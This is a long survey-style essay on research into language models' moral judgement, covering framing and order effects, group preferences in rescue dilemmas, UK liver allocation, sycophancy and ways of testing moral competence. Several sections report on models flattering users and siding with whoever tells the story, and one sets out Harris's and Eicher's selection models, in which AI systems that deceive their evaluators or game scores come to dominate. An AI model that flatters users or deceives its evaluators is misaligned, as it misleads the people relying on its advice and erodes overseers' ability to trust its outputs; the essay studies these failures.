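### "Should" and "should not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas, including whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. Each model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". The study added two other wordings and ran each of the four 30 times, collecting about 27,000 answers.

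If a model consistently takes one side or the other, its rates of agreement with the two statements should add up to about 100 per cent. The averages over all 14 dilemmas were:

| Models | Agree that they should | Agree that they should not |
|---|---|---|
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |
| Four small models with downloadable weights | 24% | 23% |

The small models rejected about three quarters of the statements in both forms, as if the word "not" were missing. The US models' agreement rates for the two forms added up to nearly 100 per cent on average, but not in every dilemma. In the robbery case, they agreed 40 per cent of the time that the man should rob the store and only 2 per cent of the time that he should not.

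A person could sensibly reject both statements if they thought the action was permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun had people read 198 of the responses to check for this view, and only one response took it. The readers also found that 39 of the 102 responses counted as endorsing an action did not endorse it, and that in 26 of the 198 the model's reasoning contradicted its answer. By the readers' classification, support for the actions was 34 per cent with "should" and 26 per cent with "should not", a much smaller gap than in the small models' raw answers.

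The models had to answer before giving their reasons, which probably made them more sensitive to wording. Elkins and Chun measured this sensitivity as the largest gap in a model's apparent support for an action across the four wordings. For Grok 4.1, the gap was 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it. It was 18 points for GPT-5.1, 37 for GPT-5.2, 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The margins of error are wide, but there is no sign that later releases are always steadier.

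Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier claims about how closely models' moral judgements match people's cannot be upheld, because the presentation of the options had distorted the results.

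### The order of evidence

Judges and language models have also taken the same test. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) used six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts, each with one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. In an earlier experiment, legal professionals and laypeople had rated the defendants' guilt higher when the incriminating passage came last.

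GPT-4o's ratings also clearly depended on the order, and GPT-5.2's did too, but less so. Asking for a provisional rating halfway through also affected the final ratings, although GPT-4o's pattern differed from that of humans. The improvement from one model to the next is encouraging. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the newest ones.

None of this shows that models are more biased than people in general. Changing "yes" questions into "no" questions affected the models in Cheung and colleagues' study much more than it did people, but the philosophers' preference for a gamble changed by 47 percentage points when the description counted deaths instead of lives saved. To find out which is more biased, a hospital would have to compare its own doctors with a particular model on the kinds of case it expects, using the wording its staff use.

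### Choosing whom to save

A change of wording should not alter a verdict, but people disagree about whether some facts about a patient should alter it. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI’s Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) gave nine models four emergencies in which they had to pick one of several people, such as whom to take into a boat with room for one swimmer or whom to hit with a car that has no brakes. The descriptions mentioned only characteristics such as age, gender, race, skin colour, clothing, looks or disability, alone or in pairs. Each model answered 50 times for each of 28 sets of characteristics in each emergency, giving 50,400 answers in total.

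All nine models showed preferences. The five open models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, favoured marginalised groups more strongly, while the four closed models (two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google) tended to favour mainstream groups. If the bias came only from prejudice in human writing, one might expect every model to favour the same groups. The difference suggests that developers' choices matter too, though the study did not test what caused it.

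The emergencies also exaggerate how often such preferences would decide a real case. The models knew nothing else about the people and had no option to draw lots, so any consistent way of choosing would look like a preference for some group. A doctor choosing between patients usually knows how ill they are, and a model given that information might ignore their looks or race. The study still shows which group a model is likely to favour when everything else is equal.

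Nearly everyone would call a preference based on race or looks a bias. Age is more controversial. The models had to choose between people aged 8, 35 and 70. Many people think a rescuer may save the child because she has lived the least, while others think every life has an equal claim. A test can show that a model prefers the child, but it can't show whether that preference is right.

### One formula for every liver patient

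The United Kingdom has faced the same disagreement over donated livers. As Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the country used to offer livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre then considered how urgently its patients needed one. Since 2018, a national scheme has offered most livers according to calculated benefit.

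*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) explains the calculation. A program uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient to predict how long the patient would survive with the transplant and without it:

transplant benefit score = predicted survival with the transplant − predicted survival without it

The scheme applies the same formula to every patient, whichever doctor is on duty. Reversing the order of the patient list does not change the scores. The scheme shows no bias in operation on the tests that language models fail.

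Critics say the UK's algorithm for allocating donor livers is unfair to younger patients. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that the algorithm redirected livers from younger to older patients, but also that death rates became equal across age groups and fewer patients died in the short term while waiting.

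It may seem odd that a score for benefit would favour older people, who have fewer years left to gain. Much depends on how many years a score counts. Suppose two patients need the same liver, and doctors can predict their survival perfectly (the figures are illustrative):

| Patient | Years counted | With transplant | Without | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | First five only | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
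| Aged 65 | First five only | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aged 30 | All | 35 | 4 | 31 |
| Aged 65 | All | 12 | 2 | 10 |

If the score counts only the first five years, the older patient gets the liver, because she is likely to die sooner without it. If it counts every year, the younger patient scores much higher. Both scores apply one rule to all patients and measure something that matters. A short period makes predictions more reliable and protects people who are close to death, while a long period accounts for the decades that a young patient stands to lose.

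People could accept every number that Attia and colleagues report and still disagree about whether the scheme is biased. If they think a fair scheme should give every age group the same chance of surviving the wait, they can point to the equal death rates as a success. But if they think it should save as many years of life as possible, or that the young have a special claim, they will see a bias in its design.

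When each transplant centre makes its own decisions, one may favour the young and another the old, so their biases partly cancel out across the country. A national formula applies any bias it has to every decision, but it also makes that bias easier to find. Researchers can calculate how it would score patients of different ages, whereas it would be hard to show that dozens of doctors had each given slightly too little weight to youth.

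The distinction also explains why a more consistent model may not be a better one. A model that always saved the oldest swimmer would be perfectly consistent, but its choices could still be wrong. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a similar point about decisions in general in the title of their article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

### What the remedies can fix

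The simplest remedy for a model's bias toward the first option is to ask twice, with the options reversed the second time, and average the scores. This works if the bias is equally strong in both orders. Longer lists take many more queries, because five options have 120 possible orders, although a random selection of them may be enough.

The same method applies to "should" and "should not", but averaging can hide the problem. The small models in Elkins and Chun's study supported the action 24 per cent of the time when they judged "should" statements, and appeared to support it 77 per cent of the time when they judged "should not" statements. The models had mostly failed to respond to the word "not", but the average of about 50 per cent makes it look as if they found the case evenly balanced. It is safer to show the user both answers and give no verdict when they conflict.

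A panel of paraphrases deals with wording more broadly. The user or another program describes the case in several ways and takes the majority verdict. If each retelling independently has a 24.3 per cent chance of changing the original verdict, the average rate for changes of viewpoint, the probability that at least three of five change it is about 10 per cent.

Real panels would probably do less well, because the changes are not independent. They cluster in ambiguous cases, where most of the retellings may change the answer in the same way, leaving the majority no more reliable than a single answer. A panel also cannot correct a fault that all its versions share. If every version comes from the patient's brother, all of them will omit a fact that only the nurse noticed. Someone also has to decide which retellings preserve the meaning, which can require moral judgement.

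The panel's disagreements may be more useful than its majority verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that the verdicts that varied most when a model judged the same text repeatedly were also the easiest to change by rewriting the text. The predicted chance of a change was 15 to 25 per cent for posts on which a model was nearly unanimous, and 35 to 55 per cent for posts on which it often varied. A hospital could use this to decide which cases need a person's attention, but it would miss some fragile verdicts, since even the steadiest verdicts had a considerable chance of changing.

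Asking the model to be careful is easier but less reliable. Bessis and colleagues tried prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification, and none reliably removed the effects of order. Longer reasoning has had mixed results. It more than halved Grok's sensitivity to wording, but four reasoning models that judged the Reddit conflicts still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts. One of them, QwQ-32B, often revisited its conclusions and was the least stable of the four.

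Hiding characteristics works well for a name that appears in one place, but less well for race, which a postal code can reveal. If a hospital removes names from a file but leaves photographs, the model can still judge people by their faces. According to *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o and other models judged people's characters from their faces, and their judgements of competence depended on faces more strongly than people's did. Faces also influenced simulated hiring decisions, though the researchers had told the model to follow its instincts when unsure.

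Sometimes the hidden detail is also relevant. In the antibiotic case, a program given no information about the patient's religion cannot distinguish his long-standing belief from a sudden fear. The hospital's file could state that he has a long-standing religious objection without naming the religion. This prevents the program from favouring one faith over another and keeps the fact that bears on his autonomy, but it requires whoever edits the file to know which facts matter.

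None of these remedies would change the order of patients on the liver list. The score already gives identical patients the same result, however their cases are worded, and hiding a patient's age would not remove the effect of medical facts that vary with age. To help younger patients, the people in charge would have to change what the score counts, for example by including more years of survival. Some older patients would then wait longer or die, and older patients could reasonably ask why the new formula is fairer.

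## Whether automation removes bad incentives

A surgeon choosing which patient gets a kidney may be a friend of one of the candidates, and members of a hospital's ethics committee may worry about annoying the director. A moral verdict can win votes for a politician or readers for a columnist. A program has no career, family or bank account, so it gains nothing whichever patient it picks. Anderson and Anderson think people stress whichever duty serves their own interests, and they see machines as a chance to do better. They cite Eric Dietrich's suggestion that competition may have left people with an inherited tendency to behave unethically, which engineers could leave out of a machine.

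The argument is a good one for the program itself, since a friendship can influence even a surgeon who sincerely believes it has not. But people still want particular verdicts from the program, and they can influence how someone describes the case, who sets the standard, what the developer sells and which answers training rewards.

### Writing the case to suit the verdict

In the antibiotic case, the patient's brother may want the doctor to try again. If he convinces the person entering the case, even without lying, that the patient is partly acting out of fear, MedEthEx will recommend trying again. With a language model, he can write the description himself and choose what to leave out.

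Many language models side with whoever tells the story. Researchers call a model morally sycophantic if it clears the narrator no matter which party to a conflict is narrating. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models on 1,000 conflicts from Reddit, each written from both sides. In one version of one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3 per cent of pairs when accessed through the programming interface (API) and in 43.0 per cent through the public chat app.

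These figures probably overstate the problem. The models could only judge the narrator at fault or not at fault, so a judge who thought nobody in the family had done anything wrong would have to clear both narrators. But DeepSeek judged the same conflicts both times, so their ambiguity cannot by itself explain why one rate is almost twice the other.

Someone who dislikes a verdict can also ask again. At the 24.3 per cent rate reported earlier for changes of viewpoint, five independent retellings would have a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.757⁵) of producing at least one different verdict. Real retellings are not independent, so the true figure is lower. Using several retellings makes a verdict steadier only if the user reports all of them. A colleague would notice if the brother came back with a fifth version of the story, but a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the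 earlier ones.

### Choosing who sets the standard

A designer can bias the standard an AI applies before anyone describes a case to it. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines AI systems that would follow the combined values of society. Baum points out that the designers must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The designers cannot ask society to decide, because society has no combined view until someone has made these decisions.

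A designer who wants a kidney program to favour younger patients could survey mostly young people, or ask whether "a child should die so that a pensioner can live a little longer". The designer could also choose a method of combining the answers that produces the desired result. If four members of a nine-person panel want age to count, they lose a simple vote by five to four. But if the designer sorts the panel into three groups of three and puts two supporters in each of two groups, they win by two groups to one. American politicians draw electoral districts in the same way, a practice known as gerrymandering.

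Some of these choices are hard to criticise because a respectable argument supports them. Designers can pick, in Baum's words, "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". For example, a hospital could survey only people on the waiting list, who have the most at stake, or only taxpayers, who pay for the transplants. Designers who know how each group will answer can choose the group that gives the result they want, then justify the choice with the argument for that group.

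The people who answer the survey can cheat too. Suppose the program averages people's answers about how much waiting time should count, from 0 to 10. One participant thinks the right answer is 5, and the other ten average 4. If she answers honestly, the average is about 4.1, but if she writes 10, it rises to about 4.5, closer to the 5 she wants. Using the median (the middle answer) instead would remove this temptation. If most of the others answered 5 or less, the median is the same whether she writes 5 or 10. But Baum cites work by Gibbard and Satterthwaite showing that, under common conditions, no voting system can remove the incentive to misrepresent one's views.

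A survey of people's values can even reward violence. If an AI system counts the values of everyone now alive, Indigenous peoples have much less influence on it than they would have had without the genocides they suffered. Baum says they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so their reduced influence is unfair and also changes the values the system follows. He also imagines a country destroying its rival so that a powerful AI system will follow only the values of the first country's citizens.

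Baum's use of "manipulation" covers some influences on people's values that he approves of, such as teaching ethics. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and he argues that they cannot get it from people's combined values once the influence has changed them.

Programs that learn from experts have a similar weakness. A hospital with strong religious commitments could train MedEthEx on other ethicists' verdicts and get a different but equally consistent rule.

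### What the developer sells

A company that sells moral advice rarely cares which patient gets a kidney, but it wants its customers to come back. A hospital that tries three programs may buy the one that most often approves of its past decisions. Someone who asks two chatbots about a quarrel may keep using the one that took her side. A surgeon's friendship with a patient affects one decision, while a company's wish to please customers can affect every verdict its program gives.

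Klem and Peters provide some evidence of this. Companies commonly write instructions for their chat apps that make the conversation warmer and more supportive, and programmers who connect to a model directly may not receive them. The researchers measured moral sycophancy and three other habits: comforting the narrator, softening criticism and accepting the narrator's account. They measured those three on posts whose authors Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The combined rates were:

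| Model | Programmers' connection | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The first three rows fit a commercial explanation, but DeepSeek also has a chat app, and its rate was lower there. The study could not identify which feature of the apps caused the differences. Some of the behaviour is harmless, since a considerate friend might also soften criticism.

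Whatever the cause, a family using the app may get different advice from a hospital that connects to the same model directly. Researchers could easily miss this difference, because a review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96 per cent of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on direct connections.

Commercial pressure can also work against flattery. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI reversed a change to GPT-4o after the public complained that the model was sycophantic. But people complain about flattery only when they notice it, and someone who hears that she was right about a quarrel may simply think the chatbot has good judgement.

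A company may also claim that its program represents society's views. Baum compares this to an authoritarian ruler holding a sham election to appear legitimate.

### Pleasing the raters

Training can produce sycophancy even if nobody at the company wants it. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Cheng and colleagues examined preference datasets that developers use in training and found that these datasets reward sycophantic answers.

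The team also compared eight models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models accepted the person's framing of the problem in 90 per cent of their answers, and the human advisers did so in 60 per cent. For example, someone who had fallen off a longboard several times and nearly collided with a car asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for doing so, whereas a human adviser replied that fear was a valuable friend.

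Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers as correct, so the gap does not by itself prove that the models were wrong. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the top comment had blamed the poster. On average, the models cleared the poster in 42 per cent of them. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up.

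Accepting a user's framing is especially risky with moral questions, because they are often worded in a way that assumes an answer. A daughter who asks "How can I get my father to stop refusing his antibiotic?" has already decided that he should take it. A model that responds with five persuasive arguments supports her view without considering her father's.

### How much a high score is worth

Developers choose between versions of a model by some score, such as how often raters like its answers. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use in place of the merit they care about. In the simplest case,

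score = merit + gaming

where gaming is anything that raises the score without improving the answers, such as flattery. Suppose that merit and gaming are independent, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a mean of zero, so that a positive number means above average. A model with a score of *s* then has

expected merit = *s* × var(merit) / (var(merit) + var(gaming))

Here "var" is variance, a measure of how much the models differ from one another. If gaming and merit have equal variance, a model's expected merit is half its score. If gaming has four times the variance of merit, expected merit is one fifth of the score.

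Testing more models and keeping the best does not change these fractions. If a developer picks the highest scorer out of 100 models, and merit has a variance of 1, the average results are:

| Variance of gaming | Winner's score | Winner's merit | Winner's gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Of the winners in the table, the one in the last row has the highest score and the least merit. It is still better than the average model, whose merit is 0, so choosing by an imperfect score beats choosing at random. This may not hold if models that are better at flattery tend to be worse at moral judgment. For example, with a gaming variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.6 between merit and gaming, a higher score predicts slightly lower merit.

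Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, uses a similar model for the beliefs of AI systems. Each belief has a test score and a true value, and Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its score is positive but its value is negative. If the two have a correlation of ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

When merit and gaming have equal variance, ρ is about 0.71 and the share is 12.5 per cent. When gaming has four times the variance of merit, ρ is about 0.45 and the share is 17.6 per cent.

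Developers also build new models from the ones that did well, so the effects of selection can accumulate. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models an extreme case in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. Success need not increase over the generations, because a system may design worse successors. But if success has an upper limit, and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that only ever copies itself, almost all the computing power ends up with systems close to the highest level of success that any can reach.

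If people reward a system for usefulness and also, without realising it, for deceiving them, then

success = usefulness + deception

Harris assumes that usefulness and deception vary independently, so the system with the highest total score is both the most useful and the most deceptive. Even a small reward for deception is enough for deceptive systems to become the large majority. Suppose an honest system scores 10 for usefulness, and an equally useful one scores 1 more by deceiving its evaluators. If the two start in equal numbers and only make exact copies of themselves, in proportion to their scores, the deceivers outnumber the honest systems by (11/10)⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1, after 50 generations.

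The danger in this model is that people end up relying on systems that are both very capable and very good at deceiving them, since selection does not make the systems less useful. However, the model leaves out people who learn from being fooled. If people caught deceptive systems often enough and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception.

Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Systems could still score well without doing what the designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking, but deceiving a human judge would not raise their scores.

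This remedy is hard to apply to ethics, because no calculation that everyone accepts gives the right answer in the antibiotic case. A hospital could have a computer check whether an evaluator agrees with a list of ethicists' verdicts, but those verdicts would still come from people.

### A model that rewards its own arguments

A computer can measure consistency without asking anyone for a moral opinion. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming a better judge. The three Google DeepMind researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that, as encoded, no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. They then had a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, argue each dilemma from five ethical outlooks.

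For each dilemma and outlook, the model wrote eight answers. It then compared all 28 pairs of answers, in both orders, and training rewarded the answers that it judged to be better argued. Nobody told it which verdicts were right. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would help it to judge well. Tests before and after training gave these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
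| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model clears the narrator on both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and much more consistent when the options were swapped, but it sided with narrators about as often as before. It accepted users' framing more often, did slightly worse on the fables, and used "must" and "should" more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will reason from the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied.

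The model was not obviously bad at judging arguments. Before training, when its choice between two human-written arguments stayed the same in both orders, it matched human raters' preference 78.5 per cent of the time. Training made its verdicts more consistent but its comparisons of arguments less so. Swapping the two arguments changed its preference in 38.5 per cent of pairs after training, up from 29.9 per cent before.

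The increase in framing acceptance is small, and the model scored its own answers on that measure. A larger model scored the same answers and also found an increase, of 4.3 percentage points. The two models gave very different estimates of how common framing acceptance was, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages.

The study trained one small model, once in each version of the experiment, and did not compare self-judging with a separate judge, so it cannot show that self-judging caused these results. It does show that taking human raters out of one stage of training is not enough to remove sycophancy. The model may have learned to side with the narrator during its earlier, ordinary chatbot training.

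Showing the original model four carefully chosen examples, with no further training, worked better in some ways. Its moral sycophancy fell to 26.8 per cent, and its verdicts changed with the order only 2.1 per cent of the time. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of cases, a serious fault that a hospital would have missed if it had checked only the first two figures.

### Making an evaluator harder to game

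The simplest safeguard is to have someone other than the person who wants a verdict also describe the case. The patient's brother and the nurse could each write a description, and a third person could check the facts on which they differ. If the model's verdict favors whoever wrote the description, the hospital should disregard both verdicts. This uses the test for moral sycophancy as a routine check. The safeguard works less well when one side cannot describe the case, as when the patient is unconscious or the kidney would otherwise go to a stranger in another city.

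Developers should not be the only people who test their products. Eicher suggests outside review by people with no stake in a model's survival, such as a government standards body. Officials have their own interests, but they do not lose a sale when a model fails. They should test the product people will use, since Klem and Peters found large differences between the chat apps and the API.

Testers also need to keep their cases private, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass them. Even private cases become less effective if the developer can submit many versions and learn from the scores, so the testers have to keep writing new ones.

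New test cases help only if they are good. In Eicher's simulation, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the average true value by 0.060. Making scores track true value more closely over time cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. When Eicher combined both changes with random variation in the models' beliefs, the share fell by 8.7 points and true value rose by 0.122. The simulated beliefs are only pairs of random numbers, so these amounts are weak evidence about real models. Eicher also did not test the measures in pairs, so part of the combination may be unnecessary.

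Publishing the standard creates the opposite risk from publishing the test cases. Patients can object to the standard, but the brother also learns exactly which fact to dispute. A hospital can limit the damage by publishing its rule and having an independent person assess the patient's autonomy. It should also announce whom it will survey and how it will combine their answers before it collects any. Designers then cannot try several methods and keep the one whose result they like, although they may still guess how each group will answer.

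Using several evaluators helps if different things fool them. Suppose gaming causes four times as much variance in each evaluator's scores as merit does, and a hospital averages the scores of four evaluators that all respond to the same merit. If their gaming errors are independent, averaging divides the gaming variance by four, and expected merit rises from one fifth of the score to one half. But if they share half of the gaming variance, expected merit rises only to 29 per cent of the score, and adding more evaluators cannot raise it above one third.

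Language models probably share many of these weaknesses, because their developers train them in similar ways. Four chatbots may therefore protect a hospital less than a combination of one chatbot, one written rule and one experienced nurse. A moving letter from the family could change all four chatbots' answers, but it would change MedEthEx's verdict only if it led someone to enter different numbers.

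## What would show that a machine judges well

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a moral version of the Turing test. A judge discusses moral questions with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge identifies it no more often than chance. The test's main attraction is that the judges don't have to agree on a moral theory.

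But a machine passes this test by matching people, including their faults. If people tend to excuse their friends, a machine that never did so might be recognizable and fail. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore also discussed a comparative version, in which a judge sees one answer from a person and one from the machine and picks the less moral one. The machine passes if judges don't pick its answers more often than the person's. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test compared a program with ethicists instead of ordinary people, but it still measured agreement.

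Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. The 299 American participants rated its moral explanations above people's on almost every quality, including trustworthiness, but they also correctly identified the computer's explanations more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good to be a person's, which would be an odd reason to mark down a moral adviser. The comparative test avoids this problem, but it works only if the judges can recognise good moral reasoning and are not just impressed by fluent prose. Bohn is among those who still defend the idea, in *The Moral Turing Test*.

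### Marking against an answer key

Most researchers use a different method. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found moral Turing tests in only 7 of the 69 papers they surveyed for *Beyond Verdicts*. The other approaches they counted include these:

| What the researchers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 96% |
| Compared verdicts with a ground truth | 75% |
| Checked whether verdicts were consistent | 41% |
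| Checked whether verdicts were reasonable | 15% |
| Checked whether the model knew when it needed more information | 4% |

The ground truth is the answers that researchers treat as correct, which they usually get from crowdworkers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues think that moral questions have no ground truth outside extreme cases. They follow Rawls's later work, which holds that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions even when they think carefully.

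Disagreement makes an answer key unreliable. Suppose 60 per cent of competent doctors would accept a patient's refusal of treatment, 40 per cent would try again, and the researchers set the key by the majority verdict of three randomly chosen doctors. The probability that the key is "accept" is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Over many cases like this, a model that always sided with the larger group would lose about 35 per cent of the marks, though nobody has shown that it made a mistake.

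Asking more doctors makes the key steadier, but a majority can also contradict itself. Suppose a hospital's rule is to accept a refusal if, and only if, the patient understands his situation and is free of outside pressure. Three ethicists read the file:

| | Understands? | Free of pressure? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second ethicist | Yes | No | No |
| Third ethicist | No | Yes | No |
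| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every ethicist's answers follow the rule, but the majority answers break it, so a model that matched those majority answers perfectly would be inconsistent. Snoswell and colleagues cite work by Christian List and Philip Pettit showing that this problem is general.

An answer key with one answer per case can also hide a fault. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with people on real dilemmas. The models' judgements were close to people's where people agreed, but where people disagreed, the models missed much of the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. Such a model can score well by giving the most common answer each time, without its users learning that many people would have answered differently.

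Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. They call a model reasonable if its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. A model must meet all four conditions. A program that tossed a coin between accepting the patient's refusal and trying again would stay within the acceptable range but treat identical patients differently.

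Someone has to set the range of acceptable answers, and people in a slave-holding society would have set it badly. But setting a range takes less agreement than writing an answer key. People who disagree about whether a doctor should ask again after a patient refuses an antibiotic can agree that she may not hide it in the patient's food.

### Right answers and the reasons for them

Suppose two models both advise accepting the antibiotic patient's refusal, one because the patient understands the risk and the other because religious objections in its training text usually appear alongside advice to respect them. A tester would see no difference until a patient too delirious to understand the risk refused on religious grounds. Only the second model would still advise accepting the refusal.

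*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters even to someone who doesn't care whether a machine has real moral reasons, because a competent model is more likely to keep giving good answers in new situations. The paper describes three challenges in testing for competence.

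The "facsimile problem" is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Language models have been trained on the standard test questions and much commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial tests, with new cases that an imitator is likely to get wrong. UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication that interviewed co-author Joshua May, mentions an example in which artificial insemination makes a father a half-brother. This could happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son and the son's wife, making the son half-brother to the child he raises. A model that relied on surface resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest.

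Another challenge is "moral multidimensionality", which means that many considerations can bear on a case and their relevance depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Testers can change such details one at a time and see which ones change the model's verdict. They should also vary the format, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

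The remaining challenge is that moral standards differ between cultures and between fields such as medicine and law, and no test case, however clever, will remove those differences. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

Failing an adversarial test is good evidence that a model lacks competence, but passing is weaker evidence of competence because a sufficiently good imitation would also pass. For a hospital, though, an imitation that passed every variation the staff could devise might be nearly as useful as real competence. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

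Testers can also challenge a model's reasons directly. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes testing each step of a model's argument with the critical questions that suit that type of argument. If a model recommends trying again because of the likely benefits, for example, a tester could ask how likely those benefits are and what else might follow. This should expose arguments that only sound good. But a model might successfully defend an argument that had no influence on its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper among their 69 that checked whether a model's justifications were the basis of its verdicts.

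### Finding the relevant facts

The description "a competent adult refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs" contains several conclusions that somebody has already reached. A real hospital file might contain forty pages of test results, visiting times and nurses' notes, and a good judge would have to notice the one line recording that the patient had a strong sedative an hour before he refused. Almost all the surveyed papers use ready-made scenarios instead, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model.

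In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov's team tested how much this help matters. The first experiment used 12 moral cases from published research. Six language models and a group of ordinary people named the relevant features of each case, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and listed any further information they would want. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs without knowing which came from a machine. For the second experiment, the team wrote 12 new cases, removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant details. They added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new assessors.

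The team gave each model a score, β, with the ordinary people's score set at 0. The probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

1 / (1 + exp(−β))

For identifying the relevant features, the scores convert to these probabilities:

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% (β = 0.33) | No significant difference |
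| GPT-o1 | 56% (β = 0.24) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% (β = 0.17) | 47% (β = −0.14) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% (β = 0.14) | 41% (β = −0.35) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% (β = −0.21) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four models did better than people on the published cases, but on the new cases none did better and three did worse. However, no model differed significantly from people in reaching a clear conclusion in the second experiment, which suggests that the models struggled mainly with identifying what mattered.

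The irrelevant details may not be the whole explanation, because the models could have seen the published cases during training but not the new ones. The human standard was also higher than it sounds, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case. The philosophers did no better than the ordinary people on any of the five tasks. Either philosophical training doesn't help with such cases or the assessors couldn't tell when it did. If they couldn't, their ratings of the models are less informative too.

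The models in these experiments are now old. In the 2026 study by Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, eight newer models named much the same features with and without distractions. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think sceptics have underestimated models for another reason. They re-examined *MoReBench* (2025), which scores a model's reasoning against lists of considerations written by philosophers. A model answering a moral question has no reason to mention everything on such a list, so Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task of writing the list.

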